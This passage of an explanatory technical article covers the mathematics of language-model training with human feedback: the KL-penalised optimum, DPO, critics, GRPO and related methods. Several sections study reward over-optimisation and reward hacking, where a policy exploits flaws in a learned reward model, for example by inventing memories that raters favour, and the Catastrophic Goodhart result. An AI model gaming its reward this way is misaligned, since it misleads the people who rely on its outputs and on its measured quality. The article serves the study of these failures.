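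Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies every product and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the arbitrary zero of a reward model's score doesn't affect $\pi^*$ here either. The reference model matters a great deal, because any text to which it assigns zero probability also has zero probability under $\pi^*$, however high its reward.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{510}$ texts of 100 tokens. Trainers instead sample texts and use reinforcement learning to move the model towards $\pi^*$, with no guarantee of reaching it.

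### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for $\pi^*$ is Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, the belief before seeing the evidence, and $e^{r/\beta}$ measures how strongly the evidence favours each text.

Training with the penalty aims at the distribution that one would get by filtering the reference model's output by reward. Subtracting 2 from each reward doesn't affect the optimum and makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0. Suppose an editor then accepts each note with probability $e^r$, which is 14% for A, 37% for B and 100% for C. If the reference model writes 1,000 notes, she accepts 81 of about 600 As, 110 of about 300 Bs and all of about 100 Cs. The shares among the accepted notes are 28%, 38% and 34%, which match the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ exactly.

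On this reading, a developer has two separate jobs. She first decides which distribution she wants, then finds a way to sample from it, by training or by filtering. The distribution need not come from a score. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The developer sets the probability of every text that contains cursing to zero and leaves the others in their original proportions. The same method would express a rule against inventing memories of someone's father. The editor rejects C outright, and A and B keep their ratio of 2 to 1. C's probability stays at zero however warm it is, whereas warmth could make up for the invention when one score combined everything. Somebody still has to recognise that the memory is invented.

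Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for this kind of training. They argue that maximising reward without the divergence leads to degenerate text, while Generative Distributional Control, which moves a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning, works about as well as the penalised method. Distribution matching must therefore be the part that matters. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), makes the related claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching.

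The algebra is correct, but the conclusion about why the method works is less certain. Trainers never run reward maximisation to its optimum, so a run that stops earlier may still produce good text even if the optimum is bad. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account gives little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$, and that it does not explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

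### Reasoning models trained without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL term. Its reward is +1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer and −1 otherwise, with a further deduction for excessive length. The team reasoned that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so penalising that movement serves no purpose. Their model, trained from Qwen2.5-32B, scored 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's model trained from the same starting point.

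Reinforcement learning can therefore work well without penalising divergence from the reference model, which counts against the strong form of Korbak and colleagues' conclusion. But the DAPO team did see the collapse they described. In early runs with standard algorithms, the policy quickly lost variety, and samples for some prompts became nearly identical. The team's remedy changes the update instead of the reward. Standard algorithms limit how much one update can change a token's probability, commonly to 20% of its current value. At that limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, so common choices displace rare ones. The team raised the upper limit to 28%, and the policy kept more of its variety. Their breakdown of the gains covers this change and several others but doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the KL term, so it doesn't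 show that removing the penalty helps.

The form of the reward also explains part of the difference. When every correct solution earns +1, a policy that spreads its probability over a thousand different correct solutions does as well as one that repeats the same solution. Pure reward maximisation therefore neither requires nor prevents collapse. The check on the final answer also remains valid however strange the preceding text becomes. A reward model lacks this robustness because it learned from comparisons of texts that resembled the reference model's.

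Recipes for reasoning models differed in 2025 on whether to keep the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, followed DAPO in removing it, while the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two recipes that kept it, REINFORCE++ and the Kimi team's. The penalty is still the textbook method for training on human preferences, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes computing it from the reference model and using it alongside the reward model's score.

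### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the optimum can also be run backwards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

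$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, minimises this loss on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The trainer fits the policy directly to the comparisons, as she would otherwise fit the reward model, and skips reinforcement learning. The policy's implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's. In the $\beta = 1$ row of the table, C's implicit reward is log(0.34/0.10), or 1.23, and A's is log(0.28/0.60), or −0.77. The gap is 2, the same as in the fitted reward model.

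This form can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, because each reward function corresponds to some policy. DPO and the two-stage method would have the same optimum with unlimited comparisons covering every response, but they can differ with real data. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning scores responses generated by the current policy.

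Suppose the data contain only comparisons of A with B, and raters choose B 73% of the time. Minimising the loss then fixes the ratio of B's probability to A's at 1.36, but the loss doesn't depend on C's probability. A policy with probabilities 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10 for A, B and C has the same loss as one with 0.06, 0.08 and 0.86. In the two-stage method, a policy that drifted towards C would at least get a score for it, although that score would also be an extrapolation, and the trainer could look at the notes the policy was writing.

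When raters all prefer the same response, a larger reward gap always fits their choices better, so no finite gap fits best. DPO computes this gap from the policy's own probabilities, so training can push the rejected response's probability towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$. As a result, $\beta$ restrains the policy less than its role in the original objective suggests.

### Over-optimisation of a learned reward

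Suppose a better-informed judge reads the condolence notes. She agrees with the reward model that B is better than A, but she knows that the memory in C is invented and thinks C no better than A. If she gives B 1 point and the others 0, the average quality of a policy's notes is its probability of writing B. In the table, this rises from 0.30 under the reference model to 0.38 at $\beta = 1$, then falls to 0.27 at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 0 with no penalty. The reward model's average score keeps rising as the penalty weakens, even after quality starts to fall, which is called over-optimisation. It happens here because the reward model wrongly ranks C above both A and B.

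Measuring the effect requires knowing true quality at every stage of training, and human judgements are too expensive to collect on that scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

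They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in most runs with no KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n has a known divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, about 0.2 nats for $n = 2$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed two simple curves:

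$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

The coefficients depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. For best-of-n, $a$ is the initial rate of gain and $b$ is the rate at which over-optimisation reduces the gain. The gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{a'/b' - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from experiments with $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it still held with $n$ up to 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

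Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and $b'$, so training could go further before quality fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Making the policy larger had surprisingly little effect. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same divergence and exploited the proxy to almost the same degree, although the larger one started out better and had less room to improve.

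Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The same number of nats can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation, so a KL budget that is safe for one method is little guide to what is safe for another.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with a KL penalty achieved a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one at the same divergence, but no higher gold reward. The penalty made training settle sooner, with about the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits how far the policy moves without improving the gold reward at a given divergence, and a developer still has to find out where to stop.

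### Why quality falls

Random error in the proxy doesn't by itself explain a decline in true reward. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing responses with high scores selects for both quality and favourable noise, in proportion to their variances. The expected true reward still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. If the variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average has an expected true reward 1 point above average.

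Quality falls only if the proxy's errors are related to the kind of text that optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a proxy may learn to reward length, even well beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in similar experiments write very long answers when a short one was preferable.

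Because the gold model stands in for raters, the experiment can measure how far a reward model departs from the ratings but, by design, not how far the ratings depart from what people need. If raters preferred C because they couldn't tell that the memory is false, the gold model would also score C higher. Training could then lead the language model to invent more and more memories while the gold score kept rising.

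DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements of which response was better in place of a gold reward. The curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

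### When the penalty gives no protection

Whether a large enough $\beta$ keeps a policy safe, if not especially good, depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proxy reward can be written as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a response and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as $t$ grows. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any positive KL budget, some policy reaches the target in expectation while staying within the budget.

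The new policy raises the probability of responses that score above a very large reward $t$ to $c/t$ and leaves the relative probabilities of other responses almost unchanged. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. For example, a reference model might produce a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. With $c = 10$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the new policy writes such a response once in a thousand times. The average reward rises by more than 10, and the divergence is about 0.02 nats. With $t$ at a million, the policy writes such a response once in 100,000 times. The average reward rises by as much, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

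The trick fails when the reward has a light tail. If rewards above $t$ have probability $e^{-t}$, the same gain of 10 requires a divergence of about 10 nats, and choosing a more extreme $t$ doesn't reduce it. So if true quality is light-tailed, it can hardly change when the divergence is tiny. If errors give the proxy reward a heavy tail, a policy can then get an enormous proxy reward while its responses are on average no better than the reference model's. A heavy-tailed proxy reward also makes $Z(x)$ infinite for every $\beta$, so the optimum $\pi^*$ does not exist.

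Kwa and colleagues note that the theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them, since a policy can't learn to produce a one-in-a-trillion response that it never samples. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B, by scoring tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched specifically for high-scoring nonsense, they found texts so improbable that writing one of them 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by about 0.02. A model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum, and the theorem matters only if that maximum is very high. Capping the reward avoids the failure but ignores real differences above the cap.

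The heavy-tail result shows a limit on what the penalty can guarantee, but it probably does not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets true quality grow without limit. Since quality fell in the experiments and the open reward models looked light-tailed, they suspect that the errors depended on quality, as in the example of answer length. They do not rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's own models.

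### More comparisons and better reward models

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The reasoning assumes, for simplicity, that response qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and picking it produces a KL divergence of roughly $\log n$ nats. A divergence of $K$ nats therefore raises quality by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which accounts for the initial square-root rise that Korbak and colleagues could not explain. The data impose a similar limit, because $M$ comparisons involve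 at most $2M$ responses and don't help to choose among the rest.

Their tests updated the earlier design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward with clean labels, and about 95% when realistic noise flipped a third of them. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so it is less certain exactly how the reward grows than that it grows slowly. Raising $M$ from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

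The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data would justify about 2.3 more nats. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n sampling and a simulation of $\pi^*$ that reweights 8,192 stored responses per prompt. They left policy training and human preferences to future work. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the 2.3-nat figure may not apply to it.

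Fresh comparisons are worth more if they concern what the policy now writes. Under Gao and colleagues' curve, a trainer who splits a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one ends with

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d + b' \log k)$$

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar diminishing returns in experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but helped less each time. It also reports that over-optimisation has recurred across training methods and model sizes since the first measurements.

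*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists other ways researchers have tried to improve the reward model: taking account of its uncertainty, merging several models into one, or separating out the part of the score that a policy can exploit. A developer can't choose among these methods by accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons alone, because the set contains only texts that existed before training and the damage comes from texts that training produces. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which concerns reward models that write out their verdicts, notes that earlier evaluations already distinguish such accuracy from the performance of the resulting policy.

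An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. This can help with unfamiliar text, because the trainer can lower the reward when the models disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title reports that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Comparing the models' scores doesn't reveal an error that they all share. For example, five reward models trained on raters who loved note C will all score it highest.

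## Estimating the value of an unfinished text

A reward model scores a condolence note only once the note is complete, but the policy gradient uses an advantage for every token. If notes A, B and C receive rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the trainer has to decide how much of B's one point to credit to its first word. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. With correct values for unfinished texts, the trainer could calculate each token's credit by subtracting the value before the token from the value after it. In practice, the trainer has to estimate those values from the scores of finished texts.

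### The critic in PPO

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that trains a critic alongside the policy. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the usual critic as a copy of the language model with a *value head*, a layer that turns the network's internal state into a single number. A reward model has much the same design, but trainers use its score only at the last token, whereas a critic estimates the value after every token.

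In the simplest form of training, the target for each of these estimates is the final reward $R$ of the response:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \sum_t \big(V_\phi(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

Among the notes that begin with "I", two thirds are A, with a reward of 0, and one third are B, with a reward of 1. The number with the smallest average squared distance from these rewards is their mean, 0.33. The critic can therefore learn the value of an opening even though nobody rates openings, which is what the 2020 sketch of an AlphaGo for poems was missing.

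Under the reference model, the prompt is worth 0.5, the text "I" is worth 0.33 and the text "Your" is worth 2. The *temporal-difference error* measures how the estimate changes when one more action arrives:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

In reply B, the first word, "I", lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.33, an error of −0.17. The rest of the sentence raises it to the final reward of 1, an error of +0.67. "I" was a slightly bad start because it ruled out C, which scores highest, and the rest was a good continuation because B scores higher than A. When the values are exact, as here, these errors are the true advantages.

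A trained critic makes mistakes, so PPO usually combines the errors from several steps. *Generalised advantage estimation*, or GAE, adds up the later errors with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per token:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step error remains. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$. The first word of B then gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 instead of −0.17. The same word gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 when it begins reply A, which is twice as common as B, so its average is still −0.17. A high $\lambda$ therefore gives an advantage that is right on average over many samples but noisy in any single one, and a low $\lambda$ reduces the noise by relying on the critic's estimate of the value of "I".

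Trainers keep $\gamma$ at 1 to avoid favouring short responses. Lowering $\lambda$ does not change what counts as a good response, but it can almost erase the final reward from early tokens. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward reaches a token 100 steps earlier with a weight of 0.6%, and the critic's predictions for the tokens in between make up the rest. Venkatraman and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.999888$, which preserves 40% of the signal over 8,192 tokens, worked better than 1 on a set of reasoning puzzles. They note that several earlier studies, including one by DeepSeek that tried 0.95 and 1, compared 1 only with much smaller values.

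### Comparing whole responses in a group

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, needs no critic. The trainer samples $K$ responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, give the advantage of response $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. Suppose the reference model writes A, A, B and C. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.83, so B's advantage is 0.25 / 0.83, or +0.30, and every token of B receives it.

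| Part of reply B | Critic, λ = 0 | Critic, λ = 1 | Group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | −0.17 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| The rest | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.30 |

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the policy gradient and calls this uniform credit a failure of credit assignment, since a decisive step in an argument gets the same advantage as a filler word. "Failure" is a little strong. In the group above, "I" gets −0.90 in each copy of A and +0.30 in B, which total −1.51 when summed before rounding, while "Your" gets +1.51 in C, so the update as a whole still makes "I" less likely. Uniform credit adds noise, which averages out over more samples. There is much more of this noise in a response of several thousand tokens, most of which had no influence on the result.

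If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With right-or-wrong rewards, this happens whenever a problem is too easy or too hard for the current policy. Reward models rarely produce exact ties, but dividing by the standard deviation means that differences too small to be meaningful can drive as large an update as clear ones. For example, scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 give exactly the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2.

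### Why a bad baseline costs only noise

The critic's value and the group's average are both *baselines*, numbers that the trainer subtracts from the reward. As with the true value of a state, subtracting any number that does not depend on the next token leaves the average update unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = b(s_t) \sum_{y} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

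Suppose a badly trained critic values the prompt at 5 instead of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the first words of A, B and C then get advantages of −5, −4 and −3, so each sample lowers the probability of its own first word. Over many samples the error cancels out, and "Your" still becomes more likely relative to "I". The error makes training slow and unstable but doesn't change its goal. An error in the reward model is worse, because it changes which policy is best. With $\lambda$ below 1, the critic's errors no longer cancel out and can bias the update.

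The baseline may also use information that the policy doesn't have, as long as that information is independent of the next token given the text so far. A response's own final reward doesn't qualify, because it depends partly on the next token. GRPO breaks this rule by including each response in the average it is compared with. A variant called RLOO compares each response only with the others, which gives B an advantage of 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 before any division, while GRPO gives it 0.25. The harm is slight because GRPO's advantage is $(K-1)/K$ times RLOO's for every response.

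The same reasoning weakens another of Mishra and colleagues' objections. They find that in tasks with a reward at every turn, GRPO's advantage estimate has a bias that grows from turn to turn, because it counts rewards the model has already received. The estimate is indeed biased, but the current action cannot affect past rewards, so they act as part of the baseline and add noise to the gradient without changing its average direction.

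### Finishing the text to see what it was worth

A trainer can also estimate a value without a critic by having the policy finish the text several times and averaging the rewards. Each completion is called a *rollout*. DeepMind used rollouts to label AlphaGo's training positions, and VinePPO does something similar for language models by starting new rollouts at intervals along each response.

Rollouts need no second network, but accurate estimates take many of them. The value of "I" is 0.33, and an estimate from four rollouts has a typical error of 0.24, which is more than the 0.17 difference between the values of "I" and the prompt. Getting the error down to 0.05 takes about 90 rollouts. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a calculation rather than an actual run, that VinePPO uses 4.3 times as much compute per training step as PPO and nearly eight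 times as much as GRPO. The calculation assumes four branches of about 1,000 tokens for every 120 tokens of the response, or 34 extra tokens generated for each token the policy trains on.

*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this extra computation by reusing responses the trainer has already sampled. The Numca method treats the numbers in a mathematical solution as milestones, and estimates an unfinished solution's value as the average reward of all responses that reached the same numbers. Its average error was 0.136 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.164 for the group average. On science questions, where few numbers appear, it did no better than the group average. The paper's other method, Hista, matches texts by the similarity of the model's internal states, so it needs no numbers and could in principle apply to prose.

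### Why critics fell out of use

A critic about as large as the policy roughly doubles the memory and computation that training needs. It also has few examples to learn from. In games and robot simulations, an agent can take an enormous number of steps because each one takes little computation, but *ProAct* (2026) points out that a single step of a language-model agent may require hundreds or thousands of tokens. With so few examples, the critic's estimates are noisy, and training often becomes unstable.

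Critics also turned out to be surprisingly poor at estimating value. Chen and colleagues froze a model with 1.5 billion parameters, collected about 5,000 unfinished solutions to roughly 1,000 mathematics problems, and estimated the true value of each from 20 rollouts. On texts it had not trained on, a standard PPO critic had an average error of 0.161 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.169 with $\lambda = 0.95$, about the same as the 0.164 from using the group average. After training on the same texts, its error at $\lambda = 1$ fell only to 0.152. Even a perfect critic would have shown an error of up to about 0.09, because an estimate from 20 rollouts is noisy, but the critic's errors were well above that. Its estimates clustered tightly around the group average, so it had apparently learned how hard each problem was but almost nothing about how a particular solution was going.

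Developers who used PPO were thus training a large critic network to estimate a value they could get by averaging the rewards of eight samples. After DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO, most developers of reasoning models stopped using critics.

Using groups of responses also has drawbacks, which have grown as developers train agents on longer tasks. Training has to wait for the slowest response in each group, and a live interaction may produce only one, unrepeatable attempt. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains on one attempt per prompt, with a critic trained extensively beforehand. Its advantage estimates skip the text that tools return, since the policy did not write it. *SPO++* (2026) lists several related fixes, including VC-PPO, which also trains the critic in advance, and VAPO, which adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the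 response.

Training on single attempts may not require a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) does not use one, even in long training runs, and instead screens out attempts on which the policy has drifted too far. Accuracy kept improving in the run with this screening but levelled off after about 4,000 updates in the run without it. However, the method still gives every token of a failed attempt a negative advantage, including those in useful intermediate steps.

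### The same words under a different policy

A critic is hard to train partly because its target depends on the policy that finishes the text. The text "I" is worth 0.33 when the reference model finishes the note, and 0.58 when the optimal policy for $\beta = 1$, which writes B more often than A, finishes it. A reader asked to judge the text would have no reason to change her mind, since the text is the same in both cases. The reward of a finished note does not depend on the policy.

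A good judge of finished answers may therefore be a poor critic. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate how likely an 8-billion-parameter model was to solve a mathematics problem, given its partial solution. GPT-5's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.164, which fell to 0.129 when the prompt stated the smaller model's size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on that model's actual results had an error of only 0.051. GPT-5 can presumably tell whether the reasoning so far is sound, but it has much less information about how often a weaker model will go wrong after a sound start.

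### A critic that reasons before it scores

Shan and colleagues use complexity theory to argue that ordinary critics fail partly because they have to answer in one pass through the network. Earlier work had constructed decision problems in which computing the value of a state is as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. A transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in one pass, and most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than P. If it is, no such critic can represent those value functions, even if it is made larger. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can in principle solve every problem in P.

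Sudoku gives an intuition for this. Checking whether a half-filled grid still has a solution more or less requires solving it, which may take more sequential steps than a network of fixed depth can perform. But the theorem concerns specially constructed problems and does not show that the value of an ordinary half-written proof is hard to compute. It also assumes that the chain of reasoning can grow with the problem, whereas the critics in the study could write at most 1,024 tokens.

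The experiments provide more direct evidence. The researchers fixed one policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and estimated the value of 14,190 partial solutions from 16 rollouts each. They trained critics of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and repeated each setup with 10 random seeds. Ordinary critics had similar errors at every size, and their results varied sharply from seed to seed. Critics that wrote out their reasoning had lower errors at every size, improved with size and varied much less between seeds.

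The method, GenAC, splits each response into segments of about 120 tokens. After each segment, the critic discusses the partial solution and gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. The critic's prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate. The critic first learns the format from examples written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1 - (R - v)^2$, where $v$ is its estimate on a scale from 0 to 1. This reward is highest on average when $v$ equals the true chance of success. When choosing among eight possible next segments, GenAC's critic picked the best one 33% of the time and the ordinary critic 20%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

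Better estimates led to a modestly better policy. The GenAC policy, trained in a single run, averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.9% across three runs of VC-PPO (the best reached 51.2%) and 50.0% across three runs of GRPO. Most of the gain over GRPO came from two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, with almost none on MATH500 or AIME 2025. All methods were compared at the same number of training steps, but the researchers estimate that GenAC used about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO. The study is good evidence that critics can be much more accurate than they have been, but weaker evidence that GenAC is the best use of the extra computation.

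*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) uses a language model as a critic that evaluates actions in words. The critic predicts one possible course of events after an action, then says whether the action was optimal and how to improve it. This gives the policy a reason for the judgment, but a single predicted future is weak evidence of an action's expected value.

### Giving the critic the answer, or ignoring it

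A critic can use information the policy doesn't have, such as a reference solution. The rule for unbiased baselines allows this because the solution existed before the policy wrote anything. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a *privileged value function*. Given the solved Sudoku grid, a critic only has to check whether the policy's entries match.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task. In Sudoku and a collection of reasoning puzzles, the privileged critic received the correct answer. In a task about predicting a program's inputs or outputs, it received the other three responses in the group and their rewards. The privileged critic produced the best policy in every setting, with the largest gain over an ordinary critic in Sudoku. In the programming task, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average. Each setting had only two or three random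 seeds. The runs with critics also used two more eight-GPU machines than those with a group average, so the comparison between the two kinds of critic, which used the same hardware, is fairer.

Another approach is to use a critic only when it helps. Pan and colleagues measure this by *explained variance*:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

Under the reference model, the variance of the reward for a condolence note is 0.45. A perfect critic reduces it to 0.20 after the first word, so its explained variance there is 0.56. A critic that gives every text the same value scores 0, and one that swaps the values of "I" and "Your" scores −1.67. The researchers prove that a critic adds more noise than a constant baseline exactly when its explained variance is negative. Their method, EVPO, computes explained variance for each batch and uses the critic when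 it is positive and the group average otherwise.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake, a walk across a slippery grid | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop, simulated online shopping | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

The success rates come from each method's best checkpoint, tested on 32 queries with 16 attempts each. One mathematics problem accounts for about three percentage points, so EVPO's lead in mathematics could easily be luck, but its lead in Sokoban is too large for that. The other columns suggest that how much a critic helps depends on the task. PPO did far better than GRPO in the three tasks with many turns, and about equally well in mathematics. In Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 training steps, so anyone who dropped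 the critic early would have missed its benefit.

TETHER, also from *LE CRITIQUE*, blends the two baselines instead of switching between them:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,\bar{R}_{-i} + \rho\, V(s_{i,t})$$

Here $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other responses in the group. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, and after each batch the trainer adjusts it towards the value that would have best predicted the rewards. The new weight applies only from the next batch, so no response influences its own baseline. TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks in the study. It did better than the group average on two of them, matched it on one, and did worse on Sudoku.

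All the tests of critics described here use tasks with a checkable result. None measures whether a better critic helps a model to write letters, stories or advice, even though critics entered language-model training through summaries and chat replies. A researcher could easily test a critic on such text by finishing a half-written letter 16 times, averaging the reward model's scores and comparing the average with the critic's estimate. A privileged critic that reads the other responses in the group needs no reference answer, so it would also suit this kind of text. But even a perfect critic for open-ended text would predict only the reward model's score. If the reward model overrates note C, the critic will also rate the opening "Your" too highly.

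### Why a reward model cannot score half a text

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained on complete texts may assign any score to an incomplete one, because the training loss contains only scores for complete texts. For example, a reward model that scores the three notes 0, 1 and 2 fits the raters' choices equally well whether it gives "Your" a score of 2, 0 or −50. Several methods nevertheless score unfinished texts with a reward model to steer a language model without training it. They add the reward model's score for each possible next token to the token's log-probability.

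A real network will extrapolate to unfinished texts, perhaps sensibly, but its scores are misleading if it rates those texts as if they were finished. A reward model that treats "I am here whenever" as a finished note should give it a low score, even though the text is most of the way to B.

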